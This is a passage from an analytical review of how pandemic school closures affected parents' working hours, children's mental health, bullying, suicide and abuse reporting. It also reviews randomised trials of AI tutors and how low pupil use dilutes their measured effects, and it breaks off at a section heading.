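Atalay, Kobler and Michaels (2025), in *School Closures, Parental Labor Supply, and Time Use*, used the same household survey and phone data for 478 areas in 2020 and 2021 to test how much of the American effect remains under stricter comparisons. Their simplest comparison, between parents and childless adults in the same area, suggests that parents worked about half an hour more a week when schools went from fully remote to fully in person.

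That estimate is too low if childless adults were hit unusually hard in early 2020 for reasons unrelated to schools, because parents would then look less affected by comparison. Atalay and colleagues therefore let the national gap between parents and childless adults vary by month, which raised the estimate to about 2.5 hours a week for mothers and between 1.6 and 1.9 for fathers.

They then let the gap differ from one area to another, and the effect disappeared. Suppose that in 2017, mothers in one county worked three hours a week less than childless women, and mothers in another county worked six hours less. In autumn 2020 the first county opens its schools and the second stays remote, but neither gap changes. Comparing the two counties that winter would wrongly suggest that open schools add three hours to mothers' weekly work. The extra control avoids this error by measuring only how each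 area's gap changes from its usual level as local schools open or close.

Atalay and colleagues looked at how much parents worked in 2015–19, before any closures. Mothers' hours, relative to those of childless women, were already about 3.4 a week higher in areas that would later teach entirely in person than in areas that would teach entirely online, so the 2020 closures can't have caused that difference. Areas that stayed remote tended to have longer commutes and more expensive childcare, and mothers work less in places with both.

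The estimate of zero effect is less certain than it sounds, though. In almost half of the areas, the amount of in-person teaching hardly changed between the autumn and the spring, so there are few changes from which to estimate the effect. For mothers, the estimate over the two years is −0.05 hours a week with a standard error of 0.67. Two standard errors either way gives a range from about 1.4 hours less work to 1.3 hours more when schools open. The data are inconsistent with a large effect but not with an extra hour of work a week.

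Hansen and colleagues' result is harder to attribute to other causes, because they followed each area over time and found no sign that married mothers' work was already changing before schools reopened. But the effect is also small when averaged over all married mothers. If about two-thirds of them have jobs and employed mothers work about 37 hours a week, the average effect is roughly 0.033 × 37 + 0.66 × 0.76, or 1.7 hours a week.

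Much of the remaining disagreement comes from who is in the sample. Garcia and Cowan included adults over 59, which raises the estimate, but covered only large counties and adjusted for occupation, which lowers it. When Hansen and colleagues restricted their own data to those counties and months, their estimates became too noisy to be useful. Phone data may also exaggerate the effect because they measure attendance, not whether schools were open, and parents who are keen to work are more likely to send their children in. Atalay and colleagues got their smallest estimates from a tracker that recorded only what schools offered.

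| Where and when | Comparison | Effect of closed schools on parents' work |
|---|---|---|
| United States, spring 2020 | States that closed schools earlier or later | Hours of those working down 15% for mothers, 12% for fathers |
| United States, August 2020–April 2021 | Parents and other adults in the same county | 1.3 fewer hours a week for mothers, 1.5 for fathers |
| United States, September 2019–October 2021 | Married mothers in the same area over time | 3.3 points fewer at work; 0.76 fewer hours for those with jobs |
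| United States, 2020–21, simplest comparison | Parents and childless adults in the same area | About 0.5 fewer hours for mothers |
| The same, with national trends for parents | As above | About 2.5 fewer hours for mothers, 1.6 to 1.9 for fathers |
| The same, with each area's usual gap | As above | None detected |
| Canada | Cities with more or less in-person schooling | 2 points fewer mothers with partners in work |

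After the first few months, school closures probably reduced the average American mother's work by between zero and two and a half hours a week. The lower half of that range is more likely, because the comparisons that give the higher figures also show an "effect" in 2017, before the pandemic.

### Thirty-three hours of school

An American school looks after a child for about 33 hours a week, so even the highest of these estimates is puzzlingly low. Atalay and colleagues worked out how a parent with no other help should respond. In their model, a single parent lives on what she earns, can't work and mind her child at the same time, and has to be with the child whenever the school isn't. Every hour the school stops providing must come out of either her work or her free time. According to time diaries, American parents have about 1.1 hours of leisure for each hour of paid work. If she keeps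 to that ratio, work bears a little under half of the loss:

hours of work lost = 33 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1.1) ≈ 16

Counting some sleep as leisure lowers the share to about a third, or 11 hours. The average parent lost at most about one hour of work for every ten hours of school. The study's highest estimates, for parents who are the only adult at home, are three to four hours.

Somebody was looking after the children for the rest of that time, or nobody was.

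### Who looked after the children

Atalay and colleagues used the American Time Use Survey, in which people report what they did minute by minute on a single day and whether they had a child in their care while doing something else. Parents spent 14 to 19 more hours a week with their children where schools were remote than where they were open. With that much extra time each, two parents taking turns could nearly have covered a school week.

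Graduates did six to seven of those hours while working from home. In this small sample, they did not appear to work from home more than graduates in places with open schools, but unlike those graduates, they had a child with them while they worked. Parents without degrees showed no clear increase in working from home with a child present.

Those parents seem to have relied more on relatives. Where schools were remote, people over 60 without a degree spent up to four more hours a week with other people's children, and women in that group spent up to six more. The survey didn't record whose children they were, but many of these people were presumably grandparents helping families like their own. The estimates are also shaky because some shrink a good deal when the researchers weight the diaries differently. A late 2020 survey by Calarco and colleagues, cited by Atalay and colleagues, is better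 evidence that outside help was common. Sixty percent of the families in it used informal care, meaning help from relatives and friends or paid help at home, such as a nanny.

All this help put a strain on the people who gave it, and employment figures show very little of that strain. A mother who answered emails between her son's video lessons and finished a report at eleven at night could have worked as many hours as she did in 2019. The diaries show no significant drop in sleep or leisure, but they cover only about 6,600 days, so a moderate loss could easily go unnoticed. Grandparents helped without pay, at an age when the virus was most dangerous to them.

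The evidence on lost income is also uneven. In the published version of Garcia and Cowan's paper, closures reduced fathers' earnings but not mothers'. Lillard and colleagues found some evidence in tax records that single parents in Canada received more public benefits when schools were closed. None of these studies measured family spending on nannies or private classes, which probably helped better-off parents keep some of their working hours.

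### Parents with nobody else to ask

In the first version of their paper, Garcia and Cowan found that parents without a college degree lost about two hours of work a week, while parents with a degree lost almost none. They cite an estimate that 82 percent of people without a degree have jobs that are hard to do from home. Atalay and colleagues found a smaller divide. In their data, mothers with and without degrees lost similar hours, and only fathers with degrees were unaffected.

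When schools closed in spring 2020, mothers who could not work from home became 18 percentage points less likely to be employed, compared with 10 points for those who could, according to Amuedo-Dorantes and colleagues. Mothers in essential jobs, such as nursing, were also less affected than others, with a fall of 8 points. Nurses need childcare as much as shop assistants do and can't work from home, so those who kept working probably did so because hospitals still needed them while shops were shut. Some of the apparent effect of closed schools in those months was therefore likely the effect of closed businesses.

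Studies disagree on whether remote schooling reduced work more for parents who were the only adult at home. Atalay and colleagues found that lone mothers worked three to four hours less a week where schools were remote. Unmarried mothers who lived with another adult worked about 1.5 hours less, a drop that could be due to chance. *COVID-19 School Closures and Parental Labor Supply in the United States*, an early draft by Amuedo-Dorantes, Marcén and colleagues (2020), also found larger effects on mothers with no other adult at home. But the drop Atalay and colleagues found for lone mothers disappears under their strictest controls, as do their other estimates, and Hansen and colleagues found no effect on single mothers.

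A single mother who kept her hours may have been no better off than one who cut them. Married women can sometimes live on a husband's wage for a few months, but a single mother often has to go to work even when the school building is closed. Her child may then have spent the day with a neighbour, with a teenage sibling or alone. Studies of employment can't show which of these happened, so a finding of "no effect" on single mothers is not evidence that their children were well cared for.

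Evidence by children's age is mixed on whether parents stayed at home to keep their children safe or to keep them studying. Atalay and colleagues found that the lost hours came mostly from parents whose oldest child was under 13, and the 2020 draft found no effect on parents of older children. Both results suggest that parents stayed home for safety, since a fifteen-year-old can be left alone. But Hansen and colleagues found a larger effect on employment among mothers whose youngest child was at least 12 (4.5 points) than among those whose oldest was under 12 (2.4 points), although the difference may be due to chance. NBER's *Pandemic School Closures and Parents' Labor Supply* (2022) reports the researchers' suggestion that some of these mothers left work to make sure their teenagers kept up their grades. If so, schools help parents work partly by supervising learning, which a childminder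 would not have replaced.

### What an AI tutor would change for parents

This evidence partly supports von Ahn's claim that schools will survive because families need childcare. Parents did need an adult to be with their children, but for a year most of them relied on someone outside school, very often themselves. An AI tutor would not have met this need, because a seven-year-old with a patient, fluent tutor on a tablet still needs someone in the house who can make lunch and notice a fire.

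Tutoring software might have helped parents who were already at home. In the German survey described earlier, parents spent around an hour a day learning with their children during the first closure. If software had answered a child's questions about fractions, a mother on a work call would have been interrupted less. This seems most promising for children of about twelve and over, who can work alone and need an adult mainly to notice when they have stopped. Younger children interrupt for many reasons other than schoolwork. In Hansen and colleagues' data, nearly all the drop in remote working after schools reopened came from mothers whose children were all under 12, which suggests that these mothers had worked remotely to look after their children and were glad to stop.

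It is hard to say how well such an arrangement would last in ordinary times. In 2020 many relatives were out of work or stuck at home, employers put up with children on video calls, and government payments helped families through lost wages. A parent who kept a child at home today could count on less of this. But clubs, after-school programmes and other families' houses are open again, so parents have more places to send a child for part of the day. Atalay and colleagues warn against generalising from the pandemic.

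However good the software is, only some parents can work from home while their child learns there. In Amuedo-Dorantes and colleagues' sample of two-parent households, 55 percent of mothers and 40 percent of fathers had jobs that could be done from home. If a bus driver has a ten-year-old and no grandparent nearby, a better AI tutor would make the child's day more useful, but the driver would still have to find someone to look after the child.

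## Friends, safety and health: what else schools provided

During the closures, a grandparent could make a ten-year-old lunch and keep the child safe, but could not replace classmates or an adult outside the family who might notice trouble at home. Most studies find that children's mental health suffered when they lost these things. But some teenagers did better away from school, and in the United States fewer teenagers died by suicide while schools were closed.

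### Children's mental health

*School closures during social lockdown and mental health, health behaviors, and well-being* (Viner, Russell and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research from the first months of the pandemic. It covered 36 studies of 79,781 children and teenagers in 11 countries, according to MDedge's *Mental health problems in kids linked with school closures*. The studies linked closures to more distress, and six found that children exercised less. But clubs and playgrounds had shut at the same time, so Viner and colleagues could not tell how much of the harm came from closing schools.

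Finland had no national school lockdown in later waves, but individual schools and classes closed locally. Pupils whose own school or class had closed reported more anxiety and more daily health complaints than others, according to *School and class closures and adolescent mental health*. But classes presumably closed where the virus was spreading, so those pupils may have had more to be anxious about.

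Germany is a better comparison because all 16 states closed their schools in the same three days of March 2020, but from 20 April each let pupils back in its own order. Some pupils returned after less than five weeks and others after thirteen. In Bavaria, fifth-graders went back by 18 May and sixth-graders only by 15 June. *The youth mental health crisis* (Felfe, Saurer and colleagues, 2023) compared pupils in different grades of the same state, who lived under the same local restrictions, and pupils in the same grade of different states. If sixth-graders were unhappier than fifth-graders by a wider margin in Bavaria than elsewhere, the extra weeks at home are the most likely reason.

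Their survey covered 907 pupils aged 11 to 17. Each extra week of closure lowered a score for general well-being by 0.107 SD and raised depressive symptoms by 0.079 SD. Anxiety did not change. Compared with a survey from 2015–17, well-being in this age group had fallen by 0.82 SD. The average pupil had been out of school for 8.7 weeks, so the weekly effect seems to account for the whole fall:

8.7 × 0.107 ≈ 0.93 SD

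But every pupil's school was closed for at least 4.7 weeks, so this calculation has to assume that the first weeks did as much harm as the later ones. Counting only the roughly four weeks by which closures differed between pupils gives 0.43 SD, about half the fall. Felfe and colleagues' own estimates range from 31 percent of the fall to all of it.

The youngest pupils suffered most, losing 0.205 SD a week at age eleven, and the effect faded by the middle teens. It was also larger for boys and for children in cramped homes. Calls to Germany's largest children's helpline suggest a reason. When schools shut, calls about family problems rose sharply, calls about school stayed level and calls about friends fell. Family calls stopped rising once schools began to reopen among pupils who returned by 18 May, but kept rising until mid-July among those who returned later. Many of these children seem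 to have missed having somewhere to go outside the home.

Swedish evidence, by contrast, links remote lessons to less psychiatric care among older teenagers. Pupils aged 17 to 19 moved to remote lessons on 18 March 2020, while schools for 14- to 16-year-olds stayed open. *Remote Instruction and Student Mental Health* (Björkegren, Svaleryd and Vlachos, 2024) uses national health records to compare how many in each group got a psychiatric prescription or a specialist diagnosis. From April to June, the number in the older group fell by 3.7 per 1,000 relative to the younger group, a drop of 4.4 percent, mostly in depression and anxiety.

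Felfe and colleagues warned that the Swedish result might be falsely reassuring, since pupils whom no teacher saw may have gone without help. Björkegren and colleagues have good evidence against this, since unplanned and emergency visits fell even more and cases did not rise later to make up for the drop, even nine months after schools had returned to normal. They suggest that some of the missing cases were mild ones that doctors would otherwise have overdiagnosed. Remote schooling was also relatively easy for Swedish teenagers, who had good equipment and could still meet friends.

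Reopening schools seems to have helped children's mental health in California, where schools stayed closed longer than almost anywhere else in the country. A team led by Pelin Ozluk studied insurance claims for 185,735 children aged 5 to 18, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *School reopening during COVID-19 pandemic associated with improvement in children's mental health* (2025). Districts reopened at different times, so the team could compare children who were back in class with children who were not. By the ninth month after a reopening, a child's chance of having a mental health diagnosis was 43 percent lower.

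The share of children with a diagnosis rose over the period, from 2.8 to 3.5 percent, and reopening only slowed the rise. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists published a groundbreaking study on school re-openings*, reports that Ozluk made this correction after some newspapers took the result to mean that illness had fallen. The 43 percent is a difference of 1.2 percentage points divided by the starting 2.8 percent.

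The Star's *When schools reopened, mental well-being among young people improved* (2026) points out that vaccines arrived and death rates fell in the same months. The study's difference-in-differences design accounts for this, unless the districts that opened first were recovering faster for other reasons. The 43 percent figure also comes from few districts, because the data end in June 2021 and only schools that reopened by about September 2020 had a ninth month to measure. All the children had private insurance, so the study leaves out the poorest families.

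The Californian gains were largest among girls and among 14- to 18-year-olds, nearly the reverse of the German pattern. The length of the closures may explain the difference, though neither study tests this. The German pupils had been out of school for ten weeks at most when they answered the survey, while many Californians were out for a year. Younger children may suffer quickly from being shut in with their families, and teenagers may feel the loss of friends only after months.

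There is much less evidence on whether children became worse at getting along with others. The German survey asked parents whether their child often fought with or bullied other children, and the same questionnaire also covered low mood and restlessness. Scores worsened by 0.089 SD for each extra week of closure, but this change may have nothing to do with social skills. CIDRAP's *COVID lockdowns may have slowed toddler development* describes research on much younger children, who lost a good deal besides school or nursery.

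### Bullying and suicide

*In-Person Schooling and Youth Suicide* (Hansen, Sabia and Schaller, 2024) examined American death records from 1990 to 2020. Before the pandemic, suicides among 12- to 18-year-olds fell every summer, while the rate among 19- to 25-year-olds hardly varied with the season. The teenage rate rises in August in counties where school starts in early August, and in September where school starts then, a pattern that hot weather or long days can't easily explain.

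Teenage suicides usually fall in summer. In 2020 they fell three months early, dropping by 25 percent in March, when schools closed. Hansen and colleagues used phone-location data to track the reopenings. When a county went from closed to fully open schools, teenage suicides rose by 12 to 18 percent, while the rate among young adults did not change. The rise was largest in the first four months and had disappeared by the fifth.

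The researchers found that bullying fitted the evidence better than two other explanations for the rise in deaths. Easier access to guns through school friends was an unlikely explanation because the rise was mostly in deaths that did not involve guns. More time with parents was also unlikely, since the effect was about the same on weekdays as at weekends, when parents are more often at home anyway.

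Surveys of bullying usually take place in schools, so there were few during the closures. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic Disrupted Both School Bullying and Cyberbullying*, Bacher-Hicks, Goodman and colleagues used Google searches to track bullying instead. Before 2020, searches about bullying followed the school calendar and were more common in states where more teenagers reported being bullied. In spring 2020, searches about school bullying fell by 35 percent and searches about cyberbullying by 30 percent, though many people had expected cyberbullying to grow as children spent more time online. During the next school year, bullying searches were 42 percent below normal where schools stayed fully remote and 19 percent below where every pupil could attend in person.

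Bacher-Hicks and colleagues conclude that most cyberbullying is classroom bullying continued online. That conclusion is less certain than the fall in face-to-face bullying, because pupils in a national survey that Hansen and colleagues cite reported about as much cyberbullying in 2021 as before. Online searches about bullying may also have changed for other reasons, such as parents having more urgent worries.

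Hansen and colleagues estimated how much of the drop in suicides bullying could explain. They multiplied the share of pupils who suffer bullying (18.9 percent), the extra risk of suicidal behaviour among them (123 percent) and the fall in bullying during closures (63.2 percent):

0.189 × 1.23 × 0.632 ≈ 15 percent

The last figure looks like a mistake. It matches the 63 percent rise in bullying searches when schools reopened, but going from 163 back to 100 is a fall of only 39 percent. Using 0.39 instead gives about 9 percent, a little over a third of the 25 percent drop in suicides when schools closed. The 123 percent also comes from studies that can't separate the harm of bullying from other troubles in the same teenagers' lives.

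The suicide findings and the Californian findings can both be true because they concern very different numbers of children. About 7 in every 100,000 Americans aged 12 to 18 died by suicide in 2019, so a rise of 12 to 18 percent is roughly one more death per 100,000 in a year. In California the difference in diagnoses was 1,200 children per 100,000. Hansen and colleagues also suggest that the average pupil's mental health may have got worse while that of a few who were in great distress at school improved. They cite hospital data showing a 50 percent rise in suicide attempts among young women during the pandemic. They say their results are not an argument for closing schools, and they call for better mental health care and action against bullying.

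Bullying also stayed below its usual level in schools that reopened. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues think distancing rules may have helped by keeping classes apart and having more adults supervise lunch, breaks and the walk between classrooms, when pupils feel least safe.

### Noticing abuse

Every American state requires teachers and other school staff to report suspected abuse or neglect, and they make over a fifth of the country's reports. Baron, Goldstein and Wallace (2020), in *Suffering in silence*, examined what happened to reports in Florida when schools closed. Schools across the region shut at about the same time, so the researchers had no open district for comparison. Instead, they used monthly records going back to 2004 to predict how many reports Florida's 67 counties would normally have made in March and April 2020. The actual number was about 15,000, or 27 percent, lower than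 predicted.

Several details connect the drop to schools. Reports in Florida always fall when pupils are on holiday, and the fall from March to April 2020 (6,033 reports) was almost the same as the usual fall from May to June (5,956). Reports fell more in counties with more school psychologists and nurses, whose training includes spotting abuse, but not in counties that spent more on teaching or buildings. Still, a 27 percent drop is more than school staff's usual share of reports, so doctors, relatives and neighbours probably reported less as well.

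If the rest of the country followed Florida's pattern, about 212,500 expected reports were never made over two months. Investigators usually confirm 20 to 22 percent of reports from school staff, so Baron and colleagues estimate that roughly 40,000 of the missing reports would have been confirmed. In Georgia, referrals to child welfare services fell by about 58 percent compared with 2018 and 2019, and referrals from education and childcare staff fell the most, according to *Home, but Left Alone*.

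Reports of child maltreatment fall both when fewer children are harmed and when fewer adults see them, so the drop doesn't by itself show that children were safer. Some people still read it as good news. *Did child maltreatment fall under COVID-19?*, a critical blog post from Child Welfare Monitor, gives two examples: Robert Sege and Allison Stephens argued in a medical journal that physical abuse had not increased, and Anna Arons argued that abuse and neglect in New York City had declined. Arons's view has some basis, since most reports lead to no confirmed case and an investigation can itself frighten a family.

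*Child maltreatment during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a review by Huang and colleagues in which 13 studies found that maltreatment had risen and eight found that it had fallen. Many of the eight relied on official records, which depend on someone reporting the maltreatment. According to *The Impact of School Closures on Learning and Mental Health of Children*, domestic violence rose in almost every part of the world, while the share of child-protection medical referrals that came from schools roughly halved.

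*Child Maltreatment During School and Childcare Closure Due to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Vermeulen, Alink and van Berkel, 2022) reports on a survey of 444 teachers and childcare workers in the Netherlands about the children they looked after. Emotional neglect, which included leaving a child without schooling and letting a child witness violence between adults, was three times as common during the first closure as in normal times. Other kinds of maltreatment, including physical abuse, showed no clear change, which gives Sege and Stephens some support. But these teachers were seeing much less of their pupils, and physical injuries are easier to hide on a video call than missed lessons are.

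### Meals, disabled pupils and attendance

Schools could keep providing meals while closed. Hansen and colleagues mention that many American districts still handed out lunches, so families' visits to collect them show up in the phone data. Viner and colleagues found five studies of children's diets during the first closures, which did not clearly show harm. But parents who were at work may not have been able to collect the lunches.

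Sweden's schools were well equipped, but the authorities thought some pupils could not be taught through a screen. They advised schools to make exceptions to remote teaching for pupils with particular educational, psychological or physical needs, and for those who needed workshops or other equipment. In spring 2020, 91 percent of pupils in academic programmes had some remote teaching, compared with 56 percent of those in preparatory programmes, which the advice also exempted. Schools where more pupils had mental health problems taught remotely less. Some disabled pupils may have preferred learning at home. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the behaviour schools demand may bring on some symptoms of attention-deficit disorders, and diagnoses of these disorders also fell as the pandemic went on.

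When schools reopened, many pupils attended less often than before. According to the economist Thomas Dee, the share of US pupils who missed at least a tenth of the school year almost doubled, from about 15 percent in 2018–19 to about 28 percent in 2021–22. The increase in frequent absence among fourth-graders across OECD countries was smaller but persisted in 2023.

Isolation rules kept many children at home in 2021–22, but they can't explain absences two years later. Before the pandemic, most families did not decide each morning whether a child would go to school. The closures may have turned attendance into a choice, and a parent who now works from home finds it easier to let a child with a slight cold stay in bed. The OECD figures average countries with short and long closures, so they don't prove that closures broke the habit. If they did, a habit that schools had taken for granted weakened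 in only a year or so.

### What each role requires

The table sets out what each role seems to need, judging from this evidence, and what an AI system might contribute.

| Role | Trained adult | Other children | A building | What AI could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship and learning to get along | Helpful, not essential | Essential | Any place to meet | Time, if it shortens lessons |
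| Time away from a difficult home | Any trustworthy adult | Helpful | Essential | Very little |
| Preventing bullying | Essential | They are the source of the risk | No | A private way to report it |
| Noticing abuse or distress | Essential | No | Helpful, because adults see the child in person | Warnings from what a pupil writes or says |
| Acting on abuse or distress | Essential | No | No | Paperwork |
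| Meals | No | No | A kitchen and somewhere to collect food | Nothing |
| Support for disabled pupils | Often essential | Helpful | Often, for equipment | Help with reading, writing and communication |
| The habit of attending | An adult who expects the pupil | Helpful | A fixed place helps | Reminders and records |

The better mood of the tutored Italian pupils during the closure suggests that attention by itself helps somewhat. That attention came from a person, and whether children can get the same from software is a separate question.

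Friendship seems to depend more on seeing other children than on attending school. The Swedish teenagers could still see their friends, and their mental health does not seem to have suffered. This gives some support to Danner's plan to use AI tutors to shorten lessons and leave more of the day for teamwork. But the bullying evidence suggests that the extra time would be safe only with adults who know how to handle a group of children. A school that cut lessons to two hours and left pupils to themselves for the other four would have more of the unsupervised time in which bullying happens. To keep pupils safe, it would need at least as many capable adults as before, even if none of them taught academic subjects.

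Von Ahn's forecast is harder to reconcile with schools' protective role. If school becomes childcare, the cheapest staff to hire are people who can keep order and call an ambulance. The Florida pattern suggests that it matters who the staff are, since reports fell most in the counties with more school psychologists and nurses when the buildings closed. A teacher also knows what a particular child is normally like, and may notice when a talkative girl goes quiet.

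An AI tutor could detect some of what those adults miss. A pupil who would never tell a teacher about violence at home might type it to a program late at night, and a program can read every pupil's messages. But it would have only what pupils chose to write or say, and many neglected six-year-olds don't know that anything is wrong. It would also raise false alarms. Investigators confirm only about one in five reports from trained adults who know the child, and a program with less information might well do worse. Someone has to judge whether each alarm is serious, talk to the child and, if necessary, call the authorities, so a school that used such a system widely might need more trained staff.

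## How AI tutors perform with and without adults

Children learning at home in 2020 lacked good explanations and someone to keep them working. AI tutors now explain about as well as people do, at least to students who sit through the session. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, on new questions in the style of the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school. Participants took one test before and another after an hour spent with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated educational videos.

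On average, the 13 AI tutors raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. The human tutors did better than the AI tutors by 0.6 of a percentage point. The researchers considered this gap small enough to call the two equivalent, but they could not rule out a real human advantage on verbal questions alone. The cheapest model cost 7 cents a session, while a human tutor costs about $75 an hour.

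Being accountable to a person made hardly any difference in this study. But the participants were adults who had agreed to a fixed hour, and the researchers discarded sessions that were incomplete, showed little effort or involved frequent switching between browser tabs. These exclusions make sense for measuring teaching, but they remove the students who would show what happens when nobody makes them work.

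### Human tutors with AI help

In some trials, a human tutor checks the AI's messages before the child sees them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths company Eedi, reports on 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. When a wrong answer pointed to a misconception, Eedi's platform opened a text chat with a tutor. In a random selection of sessions, a person wrote the messages, while in the rest Google's model drafted them and an expert tutor revised each one until it was good enough to send. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) review this and other trials in *One Click Away*, and report that pupils did at least as well with the AI drafts as with messages written by a person.

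However, the platform presented the tutor as human in both kinds of session, so pupils thought a person was waiting for their reply. The trial shows that AI can write what a good tutor would write, but not whether pupils would have answered as readily if they had known they were talking to software.

Oreopoulos and Low also describe a trial by Wang and colleagues (2025), with about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, of software that suggests to human tutors what to say next. Pupils whose tutors had the suggestions were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was largest with the least experienced tutors. This fits the phone trials, in which what the caller taught seemed to matter more than who the caller was. A beginner with good suggestions can be nearly as useful as an expert, and the child still has a person to talk to.

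### Lessons that teachers lead

In a trial that Google DeepMind announced in June 2026, schoolteachers planned and led the lessons in which pupils used AI. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Half the classes, chosen at random, used a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini model in half their maths lessons for eight weeks, and the others had their usual lessons. Teachers in both groups got the same one-day training.

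Teachers wrote the opening prompts and began each AI lesson by explaining its aim. Pupils then worked in pairs with Gemini on a shared device, after which the teacher led a class discussion and summed up. Classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations (SD) higher on a test written by an outside organisation. The likely range runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true gain could be very small or very large. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test, so few dropped out.

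Use was unusually high, with 69 percent of pupils reaching the 12 hours Google had asked for. Of the messages, 97 percent were about the lesson, and pupils mainly sought answers in only 5 percent of conversations.

Stronger pupils gained most. The gain was 0.195 SD larger for each standard deviation (SD) higher a pupil started. On this linear estimate, a pupil one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD (0.258 + 0.195) in eight weeks, while a pupil one SD below gained about 0.06 SD (0.258 − 0.195) in the same room with the same software. Google suspects that motivation and weak reading held the weaker pupils back, which is roughly what German parents reported of low achievers at home.

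The trial did not test Google's claim that teachers are just as essential as the AI, though it may well be true, because every class had a teacher. The trial compared ordinary lessons with a package of devices, work in pairs, a fixed lesson plan and an AI tutor. A better test would give some classes everything except the AI, and others everything except the teacher.

Having a teacher in charge does not guarantee that pupils benefit from AI. In a randomised trial reported by FutureEd, pupils whose teachers got an AI teaching assistant felt less motivated to learn, and those whose teachers were already weak also scored lower on their final exams. Alp Sungu of the Wharton School, who led the study, thinks that teachers may have used the AI "as a crutch", which would suggest that an adult's presence helps only while the adult is still doing the thinking.

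In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors in statistics, data analysis and similar subjects build whatever AI tools they thought their students needed. Some built coaches that question the student, and others built role-plays with simulated clients or tools for exam practice. The researchers randomly chose which of the 55 classes, with 7,200 students in total, got the tools immediately and which got them a term later. The tools raised exam scores by 0.26 SD when each class counted equally and by 0.32 SD when each student did. Most students took the exams in person, on paper and without AI.

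Most of these instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. Use was still uneven, and one professor found that some students used the tool a lot while the rest used it once. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own classes, though the trial was too small to show which of the 33 kinds of tool worked.

### Optional help in a supervised room

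*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 middle school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, who had access to Goblins, a maths practice site with an AI tutor, during 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and pupils decided how much help to ask for. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Pupils were not randomly assigned to heavy or light use, so the heavy users may have been keener on maths.

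*One Click Away* reports a randomised trial that gave pupils access to an AI tutor but did not instruct them to talk to it. The trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended a daily session of 25 to 40 minutes in groups of about four to eight, led by a teacher or specialist. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two year groups in each school to spend these sessions on Khan Academy's exercises, with the AI tutor Khanmigo on the same screen. The other year groups carried on as before, with a mixture of teaching, worksheets and other software.

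The pupils with Khanmigo gained on average about 0.06 SD a year more, and about 0.08 in the second year. They practised for about 30 minutes a week. In the second year, when the researchers had records of every message, 96 percent of pupils tried the tutor at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days, and in only 17 percent of the exercises where they had made a mistake.

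When pupils did write to Khanmigo, only 14.5 percent of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. About 39 percent were bare answers to its questions, and 24 percent were clicks on ready-made prompts. One pupil asked for an essay on the history of pizza, and another, who had already got the exercise wrong, asked for the answer because they saw no point in redoing it.

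The practice alone seems to explain the gain. Another study of Khan Academy, without Khanmigo, found that an hour of practice raises scores by 0.0047 SD on average and by 0.0086 in the classrooms that used it best. Pupils in the Tennessee trial practised for about 10.8 hours in the second year, so the exercises by themselves should have added:

- at the average rate: 10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 SD
- at the best rate: 10.8 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09 SD

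The actual gain was 0.08, which suggests that the tutor added little. It doesn't prove that the tutor had no effect, because the trial had no group that used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off.

An adult was in the room throughout the Tennessee sessions, and attendance was 94 percent. The adult's presence got pupils to practise, which few do on their own, but not to ask for help, so the sessions provided only part of the supervision of learning.

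### The arithmetic of low use

A randomised trial measures the average effect on everyone who got access to the tutor, whether they used it or not. If the tutor does nothing for pupils who ignore it, then

average effect = share of pupils who use it × gain among those who use it

Suppose an AI tutor raises the scores of pupils who use it properly by 0.30 SD, which is about the average effect of human tutoring. The shares below are invented.

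| Share who use it | Gain among users | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.30 SD | 0.30 SD |
| 50 percent | 0.30 SD | 0.15 SD |
| 20 percent | 0.30 SD | 0.06 SD |
| 5 percent | 0.30 SD | 0.015 SD |

An excellent tutor that adds 0.30 SD for the 20 percent of pupils who use it has the same average effect, 0.06 SD, as a mediocre one that adds 0.10 SD for 60 percent of pupils. Researchers can't distinguish the two from the average alone, so they also need records of each pupil's use. Low use also makes a real effect harder to detect. At 20 percent use, the average effect is five times smaller than at full use, and a trial needs 25 times as many pupils because the required number grows with the square of that reduction.

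Researchers can estimate the effect on users by dividing the average effect by the share of users. In Sierra Leone, 0.258 ÷ 0.69 is 0.37 SD, close to the 0.38 that Google reports for pupils who completed 12 hours. That estimate is probably too high because it credits the whole gain to those pupils, though a pupil who did ten hours must have learned something too.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan says the number to "anchor on" in the Tennessee trial is 0.14 SD. That is the second-year gain, 0.084 SD, divided by 0.61, the share of their time that pupils spent in the remedial sessions that year (many had improved enough to leave). It is a fair estimate of the gain from a full year in those sessions. It doesn't measure the effect of talking to Khanmigo, because pupils who attended the sessions but never sent it a message count as participants.

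Simply comparing pupils who use a tutor with classmates who don't can be badly misleading. Suppose 20 pupils in a year group of 100 use it, and by summer they are 0.40 SD ahead of the other 80. If they were already 0.30 SD ahead in September, the tutor added 0.10 SD for them and 0.02 SD for the year group as a whole. Adjusting for earlier scores removes the head start, but not the keenness that would have made those 20 pupils improve faster anyway. The Goblins result has this problem. Also, only about one pupil in twenty uses most learning software as its makers intend, and those pupils are seldom the ones who are struggling. Education researchers call this the "five-percent problem".

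### University students who could ignore it

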